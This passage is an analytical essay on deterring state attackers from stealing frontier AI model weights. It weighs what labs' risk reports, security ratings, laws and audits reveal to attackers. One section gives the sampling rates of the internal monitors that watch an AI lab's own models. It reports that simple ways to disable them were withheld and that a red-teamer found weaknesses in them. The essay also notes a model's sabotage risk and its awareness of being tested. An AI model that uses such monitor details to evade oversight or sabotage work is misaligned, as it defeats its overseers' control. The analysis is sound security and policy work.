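If the attacker probes the first two steps until it knows how hard they are, its estimate of the chance that the whole theft succeeds falls from 20% to 5.4%, still above the 3% at which it gives up. Once it learns how hard the third step is, its estimate falls to 1.8% and it stops. But it can learn this only by trying to reach the weights, and any attempt that succeeds leaves it one step from stealing them. Strong outer defenses that attackers can test safely therefore help deter them, though in this example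 they aren't enough.

A state may not have to probe a hidden defense, because it can recruit employees, bribe suppliers or steal documents. According to *Beyond Punishment*, an article on digital deterrence, it is safe to assume that an attacker knows the targeted system fairly well, while the defender may not even know who the attacker is. Baliga and colleagues recount, for example, that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, was set to do damage only in very specific circumstances that matched the facility. Whoever wrote it evidently knew a great deal about a closely guarded site. The Iranians, meanwhile, blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage.

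Such spying partly restores deterrence for labs with strong defenses. These labs need to convince only a few foreign intelligence services, which may already know things the public doesn't. Those services also have more reason to believe their own spy than a press release, unless they suspect the lab is feeding the spy false information.

Spies' reports about a lab's hidden defenses can only partly restore deterrence, because the lab doesn't know what the spies have reported or whether they have found its best defenses. A spy who knows enough to convince an intelligence service that the defenses are strong may also know enough to help it get in. The Soviets, for instance, used what they learned from the Walker spy ring to redesign their submarine program rather than abandon it.

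### Does deterrence suit cyberspace at all?

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017), in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, argue that deterrence doesn't work in cyberspace. Networks connect everyone, so adversaries are in constant contact and always have something to exploit. Deterrence succeeds when adversaries don't act, so it is a poor goal where they are always active. Harknett told C4ISRNET that nuclear deterrence was stable because nobody could contest the damage that even a few nuclear weapons would do. An opponent can contest a conventional attack by fighting well, and a cyberattack even more easily.

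Fischerkeller and Harknett favor persistent engagement, in which a country continually repairs its own weaknesses and disrupts its adversaries' operations as close to their source as possible. Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018.

Miller and Pollard support persistent engagement but reply that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't end attacks. Denying adversaries what they want can influence which targets they choose and how they operate. Miller and Pollard also question how connected cyberspace is, since governments keep classified networks separate. Similarly, anyone can reach an AI lab's website at any time, but the lab can keep its model weights on an isolated network that attackers can reach only intermittently, if at all.

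The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Cyber Command's own vision statement, which Miller and Pollard quote, includes the aim to "deter aggression". The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* treats persistent engagement as a way to reinforce deterrence by raising adversaries' costs.

The constant stream of attacks is also weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems, because we don't see the attacks that states decided against. Atkins (2021), in *Creating Restraint in Cyberspace*, points out that New York still has power and that planes still fly in and out of Beijing. Booth and Reddie could observe such decisions in their wargame. Threats of punishment worked as well against cyber operations as against conventional attacks, but players used them far less often against cyber operations, apparently because they thought those were inevitable, and governments may be making the same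 mistake.

In *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2022) examine when cyber deterrence works. They argue that near-constant offensive action can't deal with every kind of threat. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan advocate deterrence by denial through operations against the attacker. As well as strengthening its own defenses, a government would target the hackers' servers and tools, forcing them to rebuild before they could attack again.

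This raises C in the decision rule. If it doubled the cost of an operation in the original example from 20 to 40, the state would need a 5% chance of success instead of 3%. That would protect a lab if the state put its chance of success at 4%, but not at 20%.

Secrecy is again the main difficulty, because a government that describes such an operation in advance helps the other side block it. Atkins explains that demonstrating one instead may send an unclear message. In 2016 Russian hackers got into the control rooms of American power utilities but didn't cut the power. Russia may have meant this as a warning, but the Americans had to infer that.

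Such operations have had at least one success. In RUSI's *Towards a British Approach to Cyber Campaigning*, Monica Kello and Harknett (2026) describe how Britain's National Crime Agency disrupted LockBit, a ransomware gang, and turned its members and partners against one another. LockBit never effectively recovered. Kello and Harknett don't present this as deterrence, since they expect adversaries to persist whatever defenders do. The case is also weak evidence about states, because an intelligence service pays its staff and doesn't depend, as LockBit did, on a good reputation among criminals. An AI lab would have to rely on its government for such an operation, since it couldn't lawfully break into a foreign agency's servers.

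Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that people who think cyberspace favors attackers confuse the ease of deceiving someone online with the ease of attacking. Intruders depend on staying hidden, so against a complex target they have to act cautiously or risk losing the whole operation. Defenders can deceive too, with decoys and false information. A Lawfare review of a later book by Lindsay quotes his argument that if technology favors the offense in intelligence, "defenders can enjoy the same advantage in counterintelligence."

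An intruder who suspects a trap has to work slowly even where there isn't one, which is a good argument for hidden defenses. But fear of exposure deters only those with something to lose, and a state that expects a small penalty may accept the delay. The decoy experiments didn't measure how many people would have been deterred, because participants couldn't walk away.

Lindsay has also argued that attacks on the most valuable targets are the easiest to attribute. Victims rarely investigate minor intrusions thoroughly, but they try much harder after an attack on something valuable. The attacker also probably needed a larger operation, which left more clues. This would explain why small anonymous attacks are common and very damaging ones are rare. A state planning to steal a leading model's weights should therefore expect a determined investigation.

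This argument is weaker when applied to theft. The lab may never notice that someone copied its weights, so there may be no investigation. Investigators may also fail to establish who did it, because hackers can copy, alter or invent digital evidence, as Edwards and colleagues (2017) explain. In their model, a victim is better off tolerating an attack under some conditions. A state that expects its victim to do so has little reason to worry about being identified.

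### If a hidden defense works, why deter?

A lab that can defeat attacks may not seem to need deterrence. After an American operation against Russian election interference, the cyber conflict scholar Jason Healey wrote, in a passage Miller and Pollard quote, that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you." Failed attacks can also help the defender, because they waste the attacker's time and may expose its tools.

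This argument for relying on hidden defenses is unconvincing because they sometimes fail. Even a lab that stops 99% of attempts faces the 40% risk from 50 attempts calculated earlier. If deterrence reduces the number of attempts to 10, the risk falls to about 10%. To get the same result from better defenses alone, the lab would have to cut the chance that each attempt succeeds from 1% to 0.2%, which may be much harder when its defenses are already that strong.

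Fewer attempts also save the lab money. It has to investigate every serious intrusion, since it can't tell at first whether the intruder stole anything. If an investigation costs $2 million, going from 50 investigations to 10 cuts the cost from $100 million to $20 million. But the attacker saves money too, and can spend it on attacking another lab.

Deterrence may also reduce the risk of escalation. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan argues that states sometimes break into one another's networks for defensive reasons, but the target may take the intrusion for preparation for an attack and respond in kind (as described in Defense One, 2017). A government that found foreign hackers inside an AI lab might likewise not know whether they had come to copy a model or sabotage it.

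This benefit is probably smaller than the others. Fischerkeller and Harknett conclude that fears of uncontrollable escalation from persistent engagement are unwarranted. The Cato Institute examined cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 and found that attacks neither led to further attacks nor deterred them. Rare mistakes can still be dangerous, as the strike team of 1998 shows.

Deterrence doesn't make up for a weak defense when an attacker tries anyway. A state might misjudge its chances, or a war might make the weights so valuable that it would accept almost any odds. A state that gives up on hacking may recruit an employee instead.

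A lab that reveals something about its defenses to deter attackers also helps the attackers who aren't deterred. Suppose a disclosure raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 2%. Over 50 attempts, the total risk of theft rises from about 40% to 64%. If the disclosure also halves the number of attempts, the risk only returns to about 40%. A disclosure reduces the total risk only if it cuts the number of attempts by a larger factor than it raises the chance of success.

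Labs will struggle to apply this test because they can't count the attempts they don't detect. If a lab publishes details of its defenses and then detects fewer intrusions, attackers may have given up, or they may have used the details to avoid its alarms.

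## Do published security levels tell an attacker anything?

Several AI companies publish policies on how they will protect their model weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes a Risk Report every few months, in which it names some of its defenses and admits that they aren't designed to stop capable state attackers. An attacker can use such documents to revise its estimate of p, its chance of success, and also to learn how much the weights are worth and how large an operation it needs.

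### Ten named controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is Anthropic's own label and not SL3 on RAND's scale. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect weights against most non-state attackers, such as criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, and the report lists ten "notable security controls".

| Control | What it does | What Anthropic left out |
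|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth controls | Limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems | The limit |
| Multi-party access | Makes a second employee approve access to the weights | Who can approve, and some redacted text |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices | The approved software |
| Hardware security keys | Stop fake login pages from capturing usable credentials | Little that matters |
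| Device authorization | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems that hold weights | How a device gets approval |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block copying of weights to storage outside the secure area | Which locations are inside it |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | Nothing, since the hour is the setting |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems of different sensitivity | The layout |
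| Central monitoring | Searches activity logs for suspicious patterns | What triggers an alarm |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved places, even with valid credentials | Which places have approval |

Anthropic has mostly published structural limits and withheld their settings, much as a cipher designer publishes the system and hides the key. The exception is the one-hour session, which shows that publishing some settings helps an attacker little. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". A thief with a stolen privileged login would have to move about 4.4 gigabits per second to copy two terabytes before the session expired, and the bandwidth limit presumably prevents that. Knowing the session length doesn't make the copying any faster, though the thief learns to look for a way of renewing the login.

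The list probably lowers a state's estimate of p only slightly. It rules out some easy methods, such as tricking an employee with a fake login page, but an attacker will use its best remaining method. Suppose a state thought it had a 30% chance of succeeding with stolen passwords and a 20% chance with a recruited employee. If the list convinced it that stolen passwords were useless, its estimate would fall only to 20%. The same report makes recruiting an employee look more promising, because Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the people ASL-3 should stop.

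Citing public safety, Anthropic removed an entire appendix, including its title, from between the pages that define ASL-3 and the pages on weight security. Readers can still see that something is missing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the full and public versions of an earlier pilot report and found that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and that they were justified on balance (METR, 2025).

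A marked redaction can itself be informative. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August, lists ten controls of the same kinds but hides caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary. If those six are a random selection and an attacker has to get past three of the ten controls to reach the weights, the chance that at least one of the three has a hidden caveat is about 97%. Some caveats may be trivial, and others may describe extra strengths. But an attacker who wondered whether the controls had exceptions now knows that most of them do.

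The August report is more open about the settings of the AI monitors Anthropic uses to check what its own models do inside the company. They sample 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. The monitors would examine at least one of ten actions 94% of the time at the higher rate and 2% of the time at the lower one. They are meant to catch misbehaving models rather than human thieves, but an intruder who took control of an internal AI agent would want to know which of its actions were likely to attract attention.

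Anthropic didn't publish the simple ways to disable this monitoring because it wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where its own models might find them. Those models are among the possible adversaries. thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic tested the secret by asking several models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and none named the ones it was hiding. Few defenders can question a possible adversary this directly. But the models might have known more than they admitted, and a secret is easier to protect from guesses than from weeks of probing. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

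### Admitting that states are out of scope

Anthropic's clearest statement to state attackers is that it hasn't built ASL-3 to stop them. The February report excludes from ASL-3's scope state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It repeated the exclusion in August and added that no leading AI developer meets that standard.

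This admission is easy to believe because a company with strong defenses would have little reason to call them weak, unless it wanted to lure attackers into a trap. The table uses the earlier example, in which 30% of labs are hard and the rest are soft. Attacks succeed 1% of the time on hard labs and 40% of the time on soft ones. The table assumes that every hard lab would claim to stop state attackers if asked.

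| What the lab says | How many soft labs would say it | Attacker's estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or something that every lab says | All | 28.3% |
| "We can stop state attackers" | 80% | 26.4% |
| The same, from a lab known for admitting its weaknesses | 10% | 8.4% |
| "We can't stop state attackers" | Only soft labs say it | 40% |

The state in this example attacks whenever p is above 3%, so it attacks in every row. Admitting weak security therefore does the soft lab little harm here. The admission would matter more if the state could attack only one lab, since it would avoid labs that might be hard to breach. Anthropic's statement that no leading developer meets the bar makes Anthropic less of an outlier, if attackers believe the claim about the others.

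The third row suggests a long-term benefit. If Anthropic later announced that it could stop state attackers, its history of admitting that it couldn't would make the claim more credible. The attacker in the table would still need other evidence to be deterred. A reputation for candor also takes years to build, and a company could sacrifice it for a single lie when its weights are most valuable.

Honestly publishing a low security level could still invite an attack, because a state would learn how small an operation it needs. RAND's scale puts standard state operations at up to $10 million and top-priority ones at up to $1 billion. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion to a state and getting caught carries no penalty. If the state believed that only a $1 billion operation could succeed, it wouldn't try, because it would spend as much as it hoped to gain. If it learned that a $10 million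 operation might work, any chance of success above 1% would make an attempt worthwhile.

Probably no capable state thought so highly of AI companies. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were still working toward SL3, and an intelligence service could have reached a similar conclusion from job advertisements and a few conversations. The admission is more useful to people without an intelligence service, such as customers, investors and legislators.

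An attacker may struggle to work out what a published security level covers. Anthropic's ASL-3, introduced in 2025, is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, whom the company defines as people who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. A critic argued in an online discussion that this might include people at the cloud companies whose computers run Anthropic's models. If so, the critic said, ASL-3 would not cover hundreds of people outside Anthropic who had the opportunity and motive to steal the weights. A reply from Anthropic's side said that few people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. The critic answered that physical or digital access to the machines was what mattered, even without authorization to access the weights.

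To settle the dispute, outsiders would have needed not just the policy but also the cloud companies' staff lists, floor plans and access logs, which would also help a spy decide whom to recruit. Meanwhile, the public dispute drew attention to cloud staff as a possible route to the weights.

### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies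 below level 3. SL3 isn't meant to stop states, so the difference hardly matters to an intelligence service.

Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews, saying RAND conducted them without access to its internal systems. Reuters couldn't independently verify the newspaper's story.

The objection is fair. An outside reviewer can't see hidden alarms or test whether the two-person rule works, so the real level might be higher than the rating. It might also be lower, because the reviewer can't find exceptions the company has kept quiet or controls someone has switched off. Anthropic's own documents fit the rating quite well. RAND's SL3 covers a company's own insiders, while ASL-3 excludes the sophisticated ones, so a company that met ASL-3 exactly would fall a little short of SL3.

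If Anthropic is right about RAND's access, foreign spies should also have learned very little from the ratings. A large intelligence service could learn anything RAND could learn from outside, and it could recruit an employee to find out more. A rating based on full inside access would be more accurate but would do more damage if it leaked. Security reviews therefore tend to be safest to publish when the most capable attackers could already find out most of what they contain.

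The ratings gave people other than attackers information they could act on. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and that someone should require them to. A few days earlier, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) had argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national responsibility, not a business decision for the labs to make.

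Such pressure could make up for any extra attacks that a low rating attracts. Suppose a lab faces ten attempts a year, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If a low rating attracts two more attempts, that chance rises to 72%. If the rating also embarrasses the lab into halving each attempt's chance of success, it falls to 46%. But attackers can react within weeks, while improvements may take a year or more, so the lab is worse off at first.

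Companies may respond to pressure by disclosing less. When Anthropic told Greg Casar about incidents during its model tests, Rep. Casar's office (2026) replied that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Those incidents concerned the models' behavior, not stolen weights, but a company's lawyers could take the reply as a reason not to admit security failures either. thezvi, who often criticized the August report, welcomed its candor and worried only that Anthropic might have left out worse cases.

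### From fixed levels to argued cases

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a model that reached a certain capability to have a matching level of protection, and listed the controls for each level. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied ASL-3 to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. Anthropic later decided the lists were too rigid. It still uses the ASL names, but no longer defines the levels by required controls.

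The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 asks developers for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety". The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or that double the pace of AI progress. It makes a similar recommendation for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

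Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. It reasons that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Its plan for models that automate research includes ambitious "moonshot" security projects, which might not succeed. The recommended level also depends on international politics, because companies wouldn't have to treat a foreign government as a threat to their weights if it joined a credible agreement on AI safety.

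This change makes the company's future security harder for an attacker to predict. Under the old fixed rule, if Anthropic kept it, more valuable models would get stronger protection, so p would fall as V rose. Under the new policy, V can rise while p stays the same. An argued case may describe the defenses more accurately than a label, but outsiders will find it harder to disprove or to compare with another company's. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good assessment "may be very different from another's".

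Google DeepMind has stayed closer to fixed levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework pairs dangerous capabilities with RAND levels, from SL2 for models that could help people build weapons to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These levels are recommendations for the industry, and they indicate what Google thinks a model will need, not what protects its weights today. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't use RAND's scale. It requires stronger security for models with "High" capability and gives examples of suitable measures, such as layered defenses, strict access management and independent audits. OpenAI had not yet specified what security models in the next category, "Critical", would need.

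These policies do little to help an attacker tell a well-secured lab from a poorly secured one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every company whose policy it examined had committed to securing its weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. METR (2025) has also released a sample framework for an imaginary developer into the public domain. That should help honest companies write clearer policies, but a company with weak security could copy the wording just as easily.

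### What a high level would give away

If a lab reached SL4 and convinced attackers that it had, they would lower their estimate of p, but they might also raise their estimate of V. If the industry follows Anthropic's recommendations, a lab will spend heavily on SL4 when it has, or expects to have, a model that can do the work of its researchers. A foreign intelligence service could therefore infer from the new security level that the lab has such a model or expects to have one.

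In the earlier example, where an attempt costs 30 in all and the prize is worth 1,000, the state needs a 3% chance of success to break even. An announcement that lowered its estimate of that chance from 20% to 2% would deter it. But if the announcement also raised its estimate of the model's value to 2,000, the state would need only a 1.5% chance and would attack. A lab could weaken the link between security and value by upgrading well before it needs to, or by protecting its ordinary models as strictly as its best ones, though both are expensive.

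Companies also reveal V directly. The August Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic had a model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than anything it had released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had no current plans to release the model. According to thezvi, Model 2 solved 62.8% of a set of difficult problems from Anthropic's own research, compared with 50.3% for Anthropic's best model available to outsiders. thezvi thought it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, and noted that its weights still had only ASL-3 protection.

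The public has good reason to want to know that such a model exists. But nobody outside Anthropic can buy access to it, which makes stealing it more attractive. The rule should count V as what the thief gains over the next-best way of getting a similar capability. One alternative is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If distillation gave a state 600 of the 1,000 that the weights are worth, stealing them would add only 400, and the state would need a 7.5% chance of success. If the company then blocked distillation, the required chance would fall to 3%. According to rud.is, Anthropic made a similar point in the August report, that the incentive to steal weights grows as the company closes the other routes to its models' abilities.

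An attacker can learn from published plans when to strike. Anthropic publishes its security goals in a roadmap, partly because it expects this to push its staff to meet them. If a state learned that its chance of success would fall from 20% to 2% after an upgrade next spring, it would want to attack before then, or at least hide some software in the network that might survive the upgrade. The company could publish its goals without dates, but then missed goals would be harder to notice.

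### Publishing the requirements but not the implementation

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues is meant to make a high security level more precise without exposing any particular company. Its 43 controls are public. A control states what a company has to achieve, and the company decides how to achieve it and which details to keep secret. For example, RAND's SL5 calls for keeping weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. An attacker who knows this still doesn't know where the network is, whose equipment it uses or who maintains it.

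Kerckhoffs's rule applies to whole organizations as well as ciphers. If the 43 controls protect weights only while attackers don't know about them, they are poor controls, because hundreds of engineers, suppliers and auditors would have to know about them anyway. Publishing them lets outside specialists find mistakes before companies spend billions building to the standard, and lets manufacturers start developing products that meet it.

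The standard also helps attackers plan. The group wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so a state that reads the draft in 2026 has two or three years to prepare. It can develop tools against the kinds of equipment the standard requires, try to place agents with likely suppliers, and look for methods that none of the 43 controls covers. A company with its own secret design would give attackers less notice, but fewer people would check the design for errors. If many companies adopted the same standard, a flaw in one of its requirements could expose all of them.

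The standard doesn't change anyone's estimate of p for a company until that company claims to comply. Even a true claim would leave a lot of uncertainty, because the quality of the implementation matters as much as the list. If a company has put all 43 controls in place and each has an independent 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all 43 are sound is only 42%. To be 95% sure that there are no serious mistakes, the company would have to reduce the chance to about 0.12% per control. One faulty control may not expose the weights, since SL5 requires eight independent layers, but an attacker could reasonably hope to find several faulty controls.

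Partial compliance is more awkward to announce. A company that said it met 40 of the 43 controls would show customers its progress, but it would also show attackers that three gaps remained. An attacker who found out which three would know where to start. The company could instead give its regulator the full list and tell the public nothing until it met all 43.

The strongest argument for the standard is that it replaces a vague boast with a claim specific enough to be false. A company that says "We meet all 43 controls" is wrong if it has skipped one, so an auditor can check the claim and a court can punish a lie.

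### What the law makes companies publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing modest defenses.

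The law lets companies redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A company can therefore publish that it limits outgoing data without revealing the limit. Because the company has to keep the full text, officials who later investigate a theft can find out what it redacted.

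SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. For the largest developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

That is a small penalty for a large lab. In the earlier example of paying customers after a theft, looking strong was worth $50 million to each lab, so a soft lab would gain from lying even if it were certain to pay $1 million. It may worry more about its reputation or lawsuits from investors. The law also does little to expose a bluff after a theft. Stolen weights count as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company that lost its weights to a discreet intelligence service might not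 have to report the theft to California.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its chapter on safety and security set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop. They give their frameworks and reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office. The public gets only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Companies can leave out anything that would undermine their security or expose sensitive commercial information.

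The AI Act's fines are much larger than California's. A company that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. If appearing secure were worth $50 million to that company, lying would be unprofitable once the chance of the maximum fine exceeded one in six. But the fine covers what companies tell regulators, while a foreign intelligence service sees only the public summary. The Commission's powers give the service a reason to trust that summary only if it believes the Commission has checked the company's claims.

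In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that American federal law require more disclosure than it now does. Developers would publish a safety framework, a description of each major new model and a risk report at least every six months. An attacker could compare successive reports and infer that a developer had fixed something if a caveat about a control disappeared, or had found something to hide if a new redaction appeared.

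## Can auditors or hardware vouch for a defense without exposing it?

A company needs to publish enough about its security to be believed without helping thieves. It might do this by showing its defenses to an outsider in private and publishing only the outsider's verdict. Investors rely on a similar arrangement when they trust an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts without seeing the invoices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that leading AI companies do the same, because many details of their security are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

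A favorable verdict deters attackers only if weak labs rarely get one. In the earlier example, 30% of labs were hard to steal from, and the state attacked unless it estimated its chance of success at below 3%. A favorable verdict would deter that state only if no more than about 2.3% of weak labs could get one.

### Certificates

Many companies that sell online services hire an accounting firm to produce a SOC 2 report. The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) covers the fuller version, Type 2, in which the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls the company describes are suitable and whether they worked throughout a stated period. According to KPMG, the auditor also points out any deviations from the intended design.

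The auditor measures these controls against the company's own commitments. If a lab promises customers that it will encrypt their data and close the accounts of departing staff within a day, the auditor checks whether it does. The auditor does not assess whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model weights.

A SOC 2 report may not cover a model's weights, because it generally deals with systems that serve customers, and an unreleased model may sit on research servers. The company can also leave out the controls of suppliers such as its cloud provider. Brundage and colleagues warn that a lab with a well-protected public product may still protect its stored weights badly.

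The full report lists the auditor's tests and their results, which would interest an intruder, so only customers, partners, regulators and others who know the system may use it. A lab with thousands of business customers can't be sure that none of them will pass it on. A related report, SOC for Cybersecurity, gives an opinion without listing the tests, so anyone may read it. It normally covers the whole organization, including controls that suppliers run, but the company still sets the objectives that the auditor judges it against.

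Auditors can certify that a company has a working system for managing information security under ISO 27001, an international standard. The company has to assess its risks, choose controls and review them regularly. The certificate reveals little beyond the scope of the audit, so it is of little use to an attacker.

These certificates are useful to customers, but they barely help an attacker tell hard labs from soft ones. If every hard lab and 90% of soft labs held one, seeing a lab's certificate would lower the attacker's estimate only from 28.3% to 27.4%.

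A certificate is even weaker evidence if the auditor didn't do the work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped it. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a group of former customers alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors, with only the company's name and logo changed. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the SOC 2 criteria, is now revising them, but better criteria won't help if auditors don't apply them. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives January 15, 2027 as the deadline for comments.

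### Penetration tests and bug bounties

In penetration testing, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, a company hires skilled outsiders to try to break in, under agreed rules and with a goal such as stealing sensitive data. The testers look for small weaknesses they can chain together, then report the routes they found and recommend repairs.

Testers who break in prove that the lab had a weakness, but if they fail, they may just not have been good enough. Suppose testers never get into a hard lab and are as good against soft labs as the state in the example. Eight independent teams in a row would then have to fail before the state gave up, the same as the number of its own failures calculated earlier. If the testers were half as good against soft labs, 17 teams would have to fail. That is a lot of testing, but it is much safer than letting the state try to break in, because hired testers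 don't keep the weights when they succeed.

Real tests aren't fully independent, since teams that use the same tools tend to miss the same flaws. A lab could also run thirty tests and announce only the ones that found no flaws. The attacker therefore needs to know how many tests the lab ran, how good the testers were and what they were allowed to try.

The testers' report could show a thief how to steal the weights. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposed sharing less of it. Developers would have to test the defenses of their weights regularly, including against insiders, but would tell a government agency only the categories of findings and how far repairs had progressed. The agency could then notice a lab that never fixes anything, but a foreign state wouldn't see even the categories, so it would not be convinced that the defenses are strong.

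With a bug bounty, a company pays anyone who reports a flaw. A large prize can go unclaimed even if the defense is weak. Perhaps no capable person looked, or someone found a flaw and sold it elsewhere for more money. Most outsiders also can't reach the servers that hold the weights, so they spend their time on the company's website and apps.

If someone had only a 30% chance of finding and reporting a soft lab's fatal flaw, an unclaimed prize lowers the state's estimate from 28.3% to about 25%. Even a 90% chance wouldn't lower the estimate enough to deter the state. A prize for breaking into a replica of the secure network, as in the contest described earlier, would be better evidence but reveal more.

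### Reviewers who read the hidden passages

Some outsiders already read what AI companies remove from their public reports. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of the model's misbehavior leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it also published its disagreements. It considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis, and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had made some results less reliable. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. These criticisms make METR's agreement more believable, because a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left them out.

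A reviewer can also tell readers how much it saw without revealing the contents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the material METR saw, including a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, goes further by stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers who trust METR can then judge the argument from the public text.

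These reviews were about models misbehaving. A review of defenses against theft could seldom give the same assurance, because the hidden details, such as an alarm setting or an old server, may decide whether a thief succeeds. The reviewer would often have to say that the hidden material did matter and ask readers to accept the conclusion anyway.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for this kind of review. Reviewers receive the full report, apart from anything the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the public redactions are justified and whether any redacted passage is material to their disagreements. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic.

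The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and so much of the report is hidden that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must also approve the reviewers, can request a review at other times. thezvi noted that the Trust hadn't done so for the August 2026 report. Under the policy, Anthropic also looks for reviewers with experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, who may know little about breaking into networks. Anthropic can split a report among specialists, which would make sense for the security chapters.

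Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that technical employees can read the text redacted from the public version, and the policy promises to share final unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. This lets staff object if the public version is misleading, but it also gives a spy more people to recruit. If each of 200 readers had an independent 0.5% chance of passing the report to a foreign service, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Redaction therefore protects a detail from criminals better than from states, and a lab would be wise to keep its most sensitive settings out of even the full version.

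### How closely an auditor looks

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. The levels rate confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the strength of the defenses, so an auditor could be very confident that a lab is badly protected.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks with one system, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
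| AAL-2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, internal records and interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
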